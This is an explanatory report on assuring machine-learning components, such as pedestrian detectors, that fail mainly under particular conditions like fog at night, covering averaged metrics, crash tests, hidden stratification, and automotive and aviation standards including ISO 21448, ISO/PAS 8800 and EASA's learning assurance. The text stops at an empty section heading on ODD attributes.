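# Assuring machine-learning components that fail only under some operating conditions: standards, coverage testing, fault trees and runtime monitoring

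## What is a condition-specific failure, and why does an average score hide it?

A safety-critical system can injure or kill people if it fails. Examples include a car's emergency brake, a railway signal, and a hospital infusion pump. Engineers have long built such systems by listing the hazards, estimating how likely and how serious each one is, writing requirements that keep the risk tolerable, and checking the finished design against those requirements. In ordinary software, they can check individual lines of code. If the requirement is to brake whenever an obstacle comes closer than 20 metres, a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with 20 and see whether it is right.

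Many of these systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an object detector that finds pedestrians in camera images. Developers collect images, people draw boxes around the pedestrians in them, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its boxes match the human ones. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so the training data serve as the specification, as the US National Academies argue in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs produce similar outputs. Verification has to rely on testing, because no line in the network stands for "a person in a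 dark coat, half hidden by a van" that a reviewer could read and check.

A condition-specific failure is rare overall but frequent under particular operating conditions. An operating condition is a describable state of the environment, the user or the equipment, such as fog at night, a dirty lens or a noisy radio channel. Test scores are usually averages over the whole test set, so a component can have an excellent score and still fail in this way.

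### Failure with nothing broken

A loose camera cable is a fault, and the car's electronics can usually detect the lost connection. But a detector can also miss a pedestrian in fog when the lens is clean, the processor works and the program runs as compiled. The cause is then a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a similar case in which a driver-assistance system's perception module fails to identify an object under specific conditions without any hardware or software fault. The car industry has separate standards for faults and for insufficiencies.

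The fog in this example is the triggering condition, which turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Whether the car should have been driving itself in fog depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions in which a system or component is designed to work. The ODD of a hands-off steering feature, for instance, may be divided highways with clear lane markings. Excluding fog from the ODD helps only if the car can detect fog, and the National Academies point out that such a check will make errors of its own if it relies on machine learning.

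If the rest of the system detects a failure, the car can slow down or hand control back to the driver. A silent failure is a wrong or missing output with no error signal and no drop in reported confidence. Object detectors are prone to silent failures because they output a list of boxes, each with a confidence score, and the system discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. If the detector misses the only pedestrian on the road, the list contains no pedestrian, just as it would if the road were empty. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) states that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". US regulators have investigated Tesla over whether its driver-assistance software detects when its cameras' view has degraded.

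### An illustrative detector

The example below uses two quantities to show how an average can mislead. The miss rate is the share of real objects or events that a component fails to report, and exposure is the share of operation spent in a given condition. The pedestrian detector and its numbers are invented. For simplicity, pedestrians appear equally often in all three conditions.

| Condition (illustrative) | Exposure | Miss rate | Misses per 100,000 pedestrians | Share of all misses |
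|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 0.1% | 84 | 23% |
| Ordinary night | 15% | 0.5% | 75 | 21% |
| Fog at night | 1% | 20% | 200 | 56% |
| All conditions | 100% | 0.36% | 359 | 100% |

The average miss rate is the sum of exposure times miss rate over the conditions:

0.84 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.084% + 0.075% + 0.2% ≈ 0.36%

A developer could truthfully advertise a detector that finds 99.64% of pedestrians. In fog at night it misses one in five, about 56 times the average rate, and that one per cent of operation supplies 56% of all the misses. (The two figures agree because a condition's share of the misses equals its exposure times the ratio of its miss rate to the average, and the exposure here is exactly one hundredth.)

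The average is insensitive to fog because it weights the fog result by 0.01. A detector that missed every pedestrian in fog, with the other two rates unchanged, would still have an average miss rate of only 1.16%. Leaving fog out of the test would improve the score, because the detector misses only 0.16% of pedestrians in the other 99% of operation, less than half its true average. A fleet operator needs the average to predict next year's total of missed pedestrians, provided that the mix of conditions stays the same, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether the car may drive in fog tonight.

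### Measured cases

Tests of cars on sale show gaps of this kind. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the US motoring association AAA reports a track test of four cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing its path at walking pace. AAA ran the test by day and by night, with the dummy first in ordinary clothing and then in the fluorescent, reflective clothing that road workers wear. At night the track was unlit and the cars used low beams. The table gives the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy.

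| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

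When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing at night, the Accord gave no warning, did not brake, and hit it at full speed in all five runs, even though the bottom row suggests that such clothing helps slightly at night. AAA had required every car to be free of diagnostic alerts when tested. The Tesla, by contrast, had its weakest result in daylight with ordinary clothing.

With only five runs on each side, the Accord's drop from two successes to none could easily be chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation for its drop from ten out of ten by day to two out of ten by night. A whole-vehicle test also cannot show whether the detector missed the dummy or a later stage did not trigger braking.

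Earlier tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, give some independent support for the clothing effect. The institute tested three 2023 models at 25 mph. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, at any of three levels of road lighting. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run of the study. The CR-V had already earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a score for night alone can still hide a failure in a narrower condition. Crash records show the same problem on a larger scale. IIHS finds that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% on average but have a negligible effect on dark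 roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

Testing a detector without the car shows what the detector itself contributes. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, then ran them unchanged on images of fog, rain, snow and night from a second dataset, ACDC. YOLO11m had the best clear-weather scores. Its recall for people (the share it found, or one minus the miss rate) was 0.55 in clear daylight and 0.36 at night. Its precision, the share of its "person" boxes that contained a person, barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74.

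Its confidence scores gave no warning either. Mahin and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the confidence a detector reports and how often it is right. Over all object classes, YOLO11m's error was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so by this measure it was slightly better calibrated at night. Expected calibration error is calculated only from the boxes the detector reports, so people it misses do not affect the result.

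An average over object classes can hide poor performance on one class, just as an average over weather conditions can hide poor performance in one of them. In this study, YOLO11m's mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall over four object classes, was 0.69 in fog and 0.68 in clear weather. But its score for people was 10% lower in fog. Higher scores for buses and trucks offset that drop, though the fog images contained only 23 buses.

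The clear and adverse images come from different datasets, with different cameras and streets, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with weather, and its exact size is uncertain. This does not explain why night is so much worse than fog, since both sets of images come from ACDC and the score for people fell by 35% at night and 10% in fog. Taylor and colleagues, in a much smaller project, also found a night-time gap using only BDD100K. They set a detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days, and at night, with the same threshold, it missed between 28% and 36%. Lower thresholds brought the night figure back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

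Developers have to measure where a component is weak, because intuition about difficult conditions is often wrong. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers more than 2,500 hours of driving, with about 80% of the sequences in clear weather, and a pipeline that missed 0.49% of traffic signs overall. Fog was the worst weather, at 0.72%. But the pipeline missed a smaller share of signs at night (0.17%) than by day (0.67%), and a smaller share in heavy snow than in clear weather. Reflective signs shine in headlights, which may be part of the reason. Among road types, highways had the highest miss rate, at 1.16%, and a team that sorted its results only by weather would not have found this.

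### Hidden stratification in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term "hidden stratification" for when a dataset contains subsets that nobody has labelled and a model performs much worse on some of them.

Their most striking example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They took a model that reproduced a well-known result on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed its errors. Many of the cases it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The model's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. About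 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected the easier cases. The model was weakest on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

A second model, which detects hip fractures, found 98.1% of them overall, but 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Only 38 of the 643 cases were subtle, too few to lower the overall rate much.

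Results can be broken down by subgroup only if someone has recorded the subgroup, and hospital databases had no field for "drain visible in image". *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats this as an open problem, because the failures that matter to doctors do not always correspond to the information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures come from small differences in the image signal, which are caused by how a machine acquired the picture and are not recorded in clinical logs. Similarly, a road-test log may record the weather and the hour but not the reflective strips on a worker's knees.

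### Why performance falls unevenly

Training usually reduces the average error over the training set, so a rare condition such as fog has little influence on what the network learns, just as it has little effect on an average test score. If one image in a hundred shows fog, a large improvement on the fog images lowers the average error no more than a tiny improvement on the clear ones. The National Academies describe statistical learning as trading performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. They warn that error rates rise when the rare cases become more common, for example when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts the model.

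**Lost sensor signal.** Sometimes the information does not reach the sensor. In the standard optical model of fog, the fraction of an object's light that survives a distance d is exp(−βd), where β grows with the density of the fog, and scattered grey light replaces the rest. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses this model to add fog to simulated driving scenes, with β of about 0.06 per metre at its densest setting. At that density, an object 25 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, and one at 50 metres keeps 5%. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, loses more because the pulse crosses the fog twice. At 25 metres, only 5% of the normal return remains.

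Small objects give a detector less signal to begin with, so losing some of it matters more. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors and found a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults. Children have smaller bounding boxes, as do missed pedestrians in general. Low brightness widened the gap in miss rate between children and adults.

Fog reduces light, and foggy training images are scarce, so it is hard to tell from ordinary road footage whether a detector fails because of lost signal or too little training data. Panwar and colleagues could vary the fog while keeping the scene fixed. Detectors they trained directly on foggy images outperformed a pipeline that first removed the fog digitally and then applied a detector trained on clean images. This suggests that the foggy images still held usable information, which a detector without foggy training data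 could not exploit. The scenes contain only vehicles, so it is unknown how far the result applies to pedestrians.

A network may rely on a **shortcut feature**, something that merely accompanies its target in the training data. The chest drain is one example, and the National Academies cite another, a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Accuracy stays high where the shortcut feature is present but drops where it is absent. More data of the same kind will not help, because it will contain the same shortcut.

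Updating or compressing a component after it has passed its tests can also make its performance uneven across conditions. Retraining may change the balance between accuracy in common cases and accuracy in rare ones. For example, a hypothetical update to the illustrative detector might halve its miss rate on ordinary nights, from 0.5% to 0.25%, but raise its miss rate in fog from 20% to 23%. The average miss rate would improve from 0.36% to 0.35%, even though misses in fog would increase by 15%.

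Compression, which shrinks a network so that it runs on cheaper or slower hardware, carries a similar risk. The study by Mahin and colleagues gives only indirect evidence of this, because they trained their small detector from scratch instead of compressing a larger one. At night, the small detector's score for people fell 42% from its clear-weather level, compared with 35% for the medium version of the same design. In snow, the small detector's score fell 9% and the medium one's fell 11%.

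## What do safety standards require of a learned component?

The main safety standards for cars and aircraft describe how a developer should look for a weakness such as poor detection in fog, judge the risk it adds, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. None of them sets a maximum miss rate for a detector in fog, and the developer supplies most of the numbers. A standard's scope depends largely on whether it was written to deal with broken parts, working parts that perform badly, or models trained on data.

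The documents also differ in legal force. A company must follow a standard only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, and most of the standards described here are voluntary.

### Faults and integrity levels under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers functional safety in road vehicles, meaning protection against injuries caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the second edition in 2018.

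The analysis starts with the whole vehicle. Engineers imagine a malfunction, such as an emergency brake that fails to respond, and consider it in each driving situation where it could hurt someone. They then rate each combination of malfunction and situation on three scales, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, the probability of being in that situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

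Together the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. Combinations with little risk are labelled QM, for quality management, and need only the company's ordinary quality processes. The standard gives the levels in a lookup table, which for hazards rated at least S1 and C1 is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

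In the illustrative pedestrian detector example, a failure to brake when the driver cannot react in time would be rated S3 and C3. The guidance in ISO 26262 assigns E4 to situations that take up more than 10% of operating time, E3 to those between 1% and 10%, and E2 to those below 1%. Clear weather, with 84% exposure, is E4, which gives 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D. Fog at night, with 1%, is on the border between E2 and E3, so it would give ASIL B or C. Rarity lowers the rating for fog, much as it lowered the weight of fog in the average score. The effect is limited because the braking function takes the highest level that any situation gives it, and engineers are not allowed to divide situations so finely that the level drops.

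The ASIL determines how rigorously the company has to guard against faults. For random hardware failures, the standard sets numerical targets. At ASIL D, the probability that such failures violate the safety goal should be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The standard sets no target failure rate for software. Software does not wear out, so its faults are mistakes made during development, and the standard relies on methods such as design reviews, tests against each requirement, and measurements of how much code the tests executed.

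The illustrative detector could pass all of this and still miss one pedestrian in five in fog at night. ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned, and the misses in fog are failures of nominal performance.

A training set with too little fog is arguably a development mistake, and therefore a fault that ISO 26262 already covers, at least where the developer wrote down a requirement for fog and then neglected it. But the standard's methods against such mistakes assume that an engineer can compare a piece of the design with the requirement behind it, which is not possible inside a trained network.

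A weakness outside the fault model can leave a component with no safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analyse hands-off steering that switches on by mistake on a road close to a motorway. They rate the hazard S2, E2 and C2. These add up to 6, so the function is QM and needs no safe state. They say this is because the driver is responsible for ensuring the car is inside its ODD, but they also point out that drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs.

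### Triggering conditions under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with functional insufficiencies. Engineers call its subject SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".

Abbaspour and colleagues assess the same steering hazard under ISO 21448 and reach a different result. A car is on a motorway-like road just outside its ODD. The system wrongly locates the car on the nearby motorway and offers hands-off steering, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Severity and controllability are still S2 and C2. Because both ratings are above zero, the standard requires a further assessment of the risk that remains after the safety measures (residual risk). This screening does not use exposure, so a hazard cannot be excluded merely because the condition that leads to it is rare.

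The developer then has to find the insufficiency and the triggering condition that together produce the hazard. For the detector, the insufficiency might be that the network needs strong contrast, and the triggering condition would be fog in the headlight beams. The developer can retrain the network, add another type of sensor, or exclude fog from the ODD, and then tests the car in the triggering condition again.

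This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. Fog at night was an unknown hazardous scenario until the team tested it and found the 20% miss rate, which made it a known hazardous one. Once the team has reduced the risk far enough, the scenario counts as known and not hazardous. Unknown scenarios in which the car would behave safely matter only because nobody can tell them apart from the hazardous ones in advance. High-visibility clothing may have been an unknown hazardous scenario for some makers of the cars that AAA and IIHS tested.

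Developers need targeted tests for known hazardous scenarios. To argue that few unknown ones remain, they also need some kind of search or sampling, such as long drives on varied routes or randomised simulation, because they cannot write tests for conditions they have not thought of.

How much residual risk is too much? ISO 21448 leaves the developer to choose an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles behind such criteria:

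- GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", compares the new system with the one it replaces.
- Positive risk balance requires that the safety benefits outweigh any new risks.
- ALARP requires risk "as low as reasonably practicable".
- Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

GAMAB and positive risk balance can hide a condition-specific failure if the developer applies them to the whole ODD at once. An automated car that is much safer than a human driver in clear weather but more dangerous in fog may still have a lower total risk. If the car were instead more dangerous at night, pedestrians who walk at night would bear a higher risk so that others could have a lower one. ALARP is less likely to hide such failures, because a cheap improvement in fog would be reasonably practicable whatever the total risk.

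Numerical criteria have the same problem. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If a car drives 1% of its distance in fog at night and has no events elsewhere, it could have one event per 10,000 kilometres of fog at night and still meet that target. They propose splitting the overall criterion into validation targets for separate classes of scenario, each with its own test coverage and statistical confidence. This would give the developer a separate result for fog at night.

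ISO 21448 comes close to requiring separate results for each condition, because the developer must evaluate how the car responds to the triggering conditions the developer has identified. But the developer also draws up the list of conditions and chooses the threshold. If the list omits fog, the procedure does not guarantee that it will be added.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

In December 2024 ISO extended both standards to learned components with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024). A PAS, or "Publicly Available Specification", needs less consensus than a full international standard. ISO gives the document's scope as unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. A developer therefore does not first have to decide whether a thin training set is a fault or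 an insufficiency. The scope is also wider than that of ISO 21448 because it includes AI controllers that do not need to interpret the road, such as one that optimises an engine.

ISO writes in the introduction that detailed requirements are not possible, because AI has too many uses and the technology changes too quickly. The developer must instead produce an assurance argument for its own project. This is in effect a safety case for the AI parts of the vehicle, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that they are acceptably safe for a stated use. Methods such as AMLAS, from the University of York, offer templates for these arguments.

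The argument rests on safety requirements for the learned component, and these have to be more specific than the requirement for the vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues show how a team might derive them. Their component judges whether the car is inside the ODD of its hands-off feature. They begin with a general requirement to check this with diverse sensors, then apply three safety-related properties:

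- Robustness becomes a limit on lost accuracy, less than 1%, when the satellite position is off by up to 5 metres, the camera image is blurred or noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog.
- Reliability becomes at least 99% correct classifications in day and night driving, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation.
- Fairness becomes a limit of 2% on the difference in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads.

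These figures are a proof of concept, and ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes none of them. The same component has to produce a confidence score at least five times a second, or at least 180,000 scores in ten hours. If every score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors among 180,000 scores, while the other half of the reliability requirement allows only one in that time. A developer would have to specify whether a run of wrong scores counts as one error or as hundreds.

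Whether safety requirements expose a failure depends as much on the conditions they list as on their numerical thresholds. If the developer of the illustrative pedestrian detector adopted the same three requirements, the detector would pass the 99% test in clear weather, where it finds 99.9% of pedestrians, and on ordinary nights, where it finds 99.5%. The fairness requirement would not expose the fog problem because it compares types of area and road surface, and the robustness requirement covers only up to moderate fog. A detector could therefore meet all three requirements while missing one in five pedestrians in dense fog.

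#### Data and architecture

Because the training data take the place of a written specification, developers following ISO/PAS 8800 write requirements for the dataset, collect and verify the data, and maintain the dataset after release. They also carry out a safety analysis to find gaps in the dataset that could make the component dangerous. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that every safety requirement needs a two-way link to the matching data requirements. For example, a limit on how often the component misses pedestrians in fog would lead to a requirement for enough foggy images with pedestrians at the relevant distances. If the component later failed in fog, the team could follow the link back and check whether they had collected enough of these images.

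A better dataset may not make the component safe enough, so the specification also covers the design of the system around it. It adapts redundancy patterns from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a more general report on AI and functional safety. The specification applies where the AI is itself the safety mechanism, so a network that monitors another network for signs of failure also needs an assurance argument.

#### Verification and use on the road

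The developer first tests the model together with the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, then tests the whole AI system against its safety requirements, and finally checks in the vehicle that meeting those requirements makes the vehicle safe. A detector can pass its own tests and still leave the vehicle unsafe, for instance if the braking software ignores pedestrians whom the detector reports in only one frame out of three.

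After release, the company collects field data, evaluates new risks and acts on those it finds unacceptable. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it must also re-approve any modified AI system before putting it back into operation. The hypothetical update in the previous section, which improved average performance but worsened performance in fog, would need re-approval. This would catch the decline only if the requirements included a separate limit for fog.

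The specification has a section on metrics and threshold design, but the project chooses the threshold. The specification is likely to change, because ISO's catalogue already lists it as due for revision.

### Related documents for automated vehicles

*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2025), also known as ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, verification and validation of the complete driving system in self-driving cars. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The document also includes a quantitative criterion for acceptable risk, which ISO labels an "example solution", so a developer may use a different one. Another example is a design in which the car adapts its tactical decisions as its capabilities vary. Such a car might slow down in fog until its detection range was sufficient again.

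UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, which the standards body UL first published in 2020. It is organised around the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards, pitfalls and topics that the developer has to address or justify leaving out, and it calls for independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for driving performance and prescribes no particular road test. A team can use the lists to check that it has considered weather or unusual clothing, but the team decides how much evidence each item needs.

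ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) applies to any industry. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function, and AI technologies by how well existing safety standards can handle them. In the easiest class, an existing standard such as ISO 26262 is sufficient. The document is a technical report, so it does not impose requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor with requirements, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series.

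### Why DO-178C does not carry over to a trained network

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual way to show that airborne software is fit for certification, and both US and European authorities accept it. The applicant has to show that it developed the software with a degree of care that matches the consequences of an error, from level A, where an error could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The applicant does not have to estimate how often the software will fail.

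Much of that care consists of tracing. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into software requirements, and then into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. They must link every requirement to code and to a test, and every piece of code to a requirement, so that a reviewer can find out why any line is there.

Engineers use structural coverage to check their tests, measuring which parts of the code run during the tests they wrote from the requirements. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program issues a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Three tests are enough: low with the gear up, high with the gear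 up, and low with the gear down. If some code never runs during the tests, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

Neither technique checks how a neural network behaves. The program that runs a network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero in many common designs, and repeats this for each layer. One photograph of a pedestrian in sunshine runs practically every statement, and it exercises both outcomes of the comparison with zero because some sums are positive and others negative. The tests would therefore reach full or nearly full coverage with that photograph alone, without showing how the network performs in fog.

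Tracing requirements also fails, because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as detecting a runway in haze. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how such systems behave. DO-178C remains useful for the code around the model, because the established methods can find ordinary software faults such as a programming error in the multiplication routine.

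### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed extending these methods in its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA keeps requirement-based assurance for the whole system and adds "learning assurance" for the parts that depend on training. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise sufficiently and be sufficiently robust.

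EASA applies this to the "AI/ML constituent", its term for the trained model together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Including that software makes sense for silent failures, because a filter that discards low-confidence boxes can cause a miss even if the model responded to the pedestrian.

#### Two descriptions of the operating conditions

EASA also has applicants describe operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers conditions for the complete system, such as geography and weather. EASA reserves the term ODD for the constituent's operating conditions, which must be described in more detail. For a camera system that helps pilots to land, the OD might specify daylight and a minimum visibility. The ODD of its runway detector would also need to specify the range of runway sizes in the image, viewing angles, brightness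 and blur.

The distinction matters because the same weather can produce very different images. At a visibility of two kilometres, a camera captures clearer images with the sun behind the aircraft than with the sun ahead. A developer who based data collection on the OD alone could cover every permitted visibility and still have almost no images with glare.

In EASA's scheme, the permitted range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. This is useful for the illustrative pedestrian detector, whose developer would want to exclude fog at night even though the detector does well on ordinary nights and might do well in fog by day.

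EASA gives less help with translating the OD into an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the system into learning assurance, and no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods will meet the objectives. Two applicants could therefore describe the same camera's ODD at different levels of detail, and the one with the coarser description would have fewer weak spots to explain.

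#### Data completeness, robustness and monitoring

The applicant then uses the ODD to select and prepare training data that are complete and representative, and later to monitor the data that the system receives in flight. Completeness and representativeness can conflict. In a representative dataset for the illustrative detector, 1% of the images would come from fog at night, in line with exposure, but a complete dataset may need far more of them for the network to learn from and for testers to measure the miss rate.

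EASA describes the main challenge as gaining confidence that models will perform adequately on unseen operational data and be robust in all foreseeable conditions. The robustness requirement is the closest that its introductory material comes to demanding results for each condition. Performance on unseen data is a weaker safeguard. One of EASA's objectives concerns generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it. Such bounds normally apply to an average. If a bound guaranteed that the illustrative detector's average miss rate was below 0.5%, and its miss rates in clear weather and on ordinary nights stayed the same, its miss rate in fog at night could still be as high as 34%.

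EASA expects systems in service to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. It also treats explainability as a way for engineers to find and explain poor performance in parts of the input space. If the model remains too opaque for the applicant to meet all the objectives, a separate part of the framework covers measures to reduce the remaining risk. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect degraded performance and data drift. These questions are meant to prompt discussion with the applicant and have no pass criteria.

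#### Limits on critical uses

EASA sets firm limits on where it will accept machine learning. For supervised learning, in which people label the training data, it will not initially accept constituents with items at development assurance level A or B, the levels for errors with catastrophic or hazardous consequences. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Air traffic management has equivalent limits. The model must also be "frozen" at approval, so it cannot keep learning in service.

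In conventional aircraft design, an applicant can sometimes give an item a lower assurance level than its function would demand because an independent item backs it up. A further restriction is that EASA does not allow this reduction for items within an AI/ML constituent. Together, these limits seem to rule out an obvious way to use a learned component in highly critical functions, which is to pair it with a conventional backup and certify the learned component at a lower level. EASA set the limits because methods of showing compliance are immature, and it intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

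### Proposed rules for aviation

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. On 3 June 2026, the agency released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) invited comments on the proposal until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

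The other step is a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority (2025), it contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. It would keep some of the concept paper's caution. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prevents continuous learning in safety-related systems.

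The proposal has not become a rule. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending. This first proposal is a general framework for systems that assist people or work with them. A second will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says the second proposal was planned for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. Until it does, an applicant cannot know exactly what evidence its area will require.

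A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, standards bodies based in Europe and the United States, has been drafting a companion industry standard, designated ED-324 and ARP6983. In 2024 EASA said that it would draw on the group's progress to complete its own list of accepted methods. EASA's September 2026 overview covers the NPA and the concept papers but does not mention the industry standard, so an applicant should not assume that compliance with ED-324 will satisfy the agency. The standard is also unlikely to set a maximum miss rate, because it is a process standard.

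### Binding rules

A law can require acceptable results in each operating condition it lists without mentioning machine learning. As issued in 2024, the automatic emergency braking rule from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires new cars to pass pedestrian tests in daylight and in darkness, with the dark tests run on both low and high beams. A good result in the daylight tests cannot make up for a collision in the dark ones. The rule does not include a test in fog.

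The EU's AI Act is more general. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but the Act doesn't quantify that level. Providers must declare the accuracy level and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). For cars and aircraft, the duties apply through the rules of their own sectors. In aviation, EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements.

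The table sets out the position in October 2026. "Developer" includes anyone who applies for approval.

| Document | Legal status | Results per condition | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary standard | Not for detection performance | For random hardware failures only |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | For triggering conditions that the developer identifies | Developer chooses |
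| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, due for revision | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary specification | Developer chooses | Example only |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Developer justifies | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative report | None | None |
| DO-178C | Accepted means of compliance | None | For code coverage only |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Robustness in all foreseeable conditions | Developer specifies |
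| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| NHTSA braking rule (2024) | Binding, with a transition period | Day and night | No contact in the prescribed tests |
| EU AI Act | Binding, high-risk duties postponed | Disclosure of circumstances that affect accuracy | None |

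## How can testers tell which operating conditions they have covered?

Several of the standards above leave it to the developer to list the conditions to test. Coverage is the share of a defined set of targets, such as conditions or code branches, that the tests have exercised. To calculate it for operating conditions, testers need a list of conditions, a record of which ones applied in each test, and a rule for counting. Full coverage means only that the tests reached everything on the list, so the component can still fail under particular conditions.

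### Breaking an ODD into attributes and values

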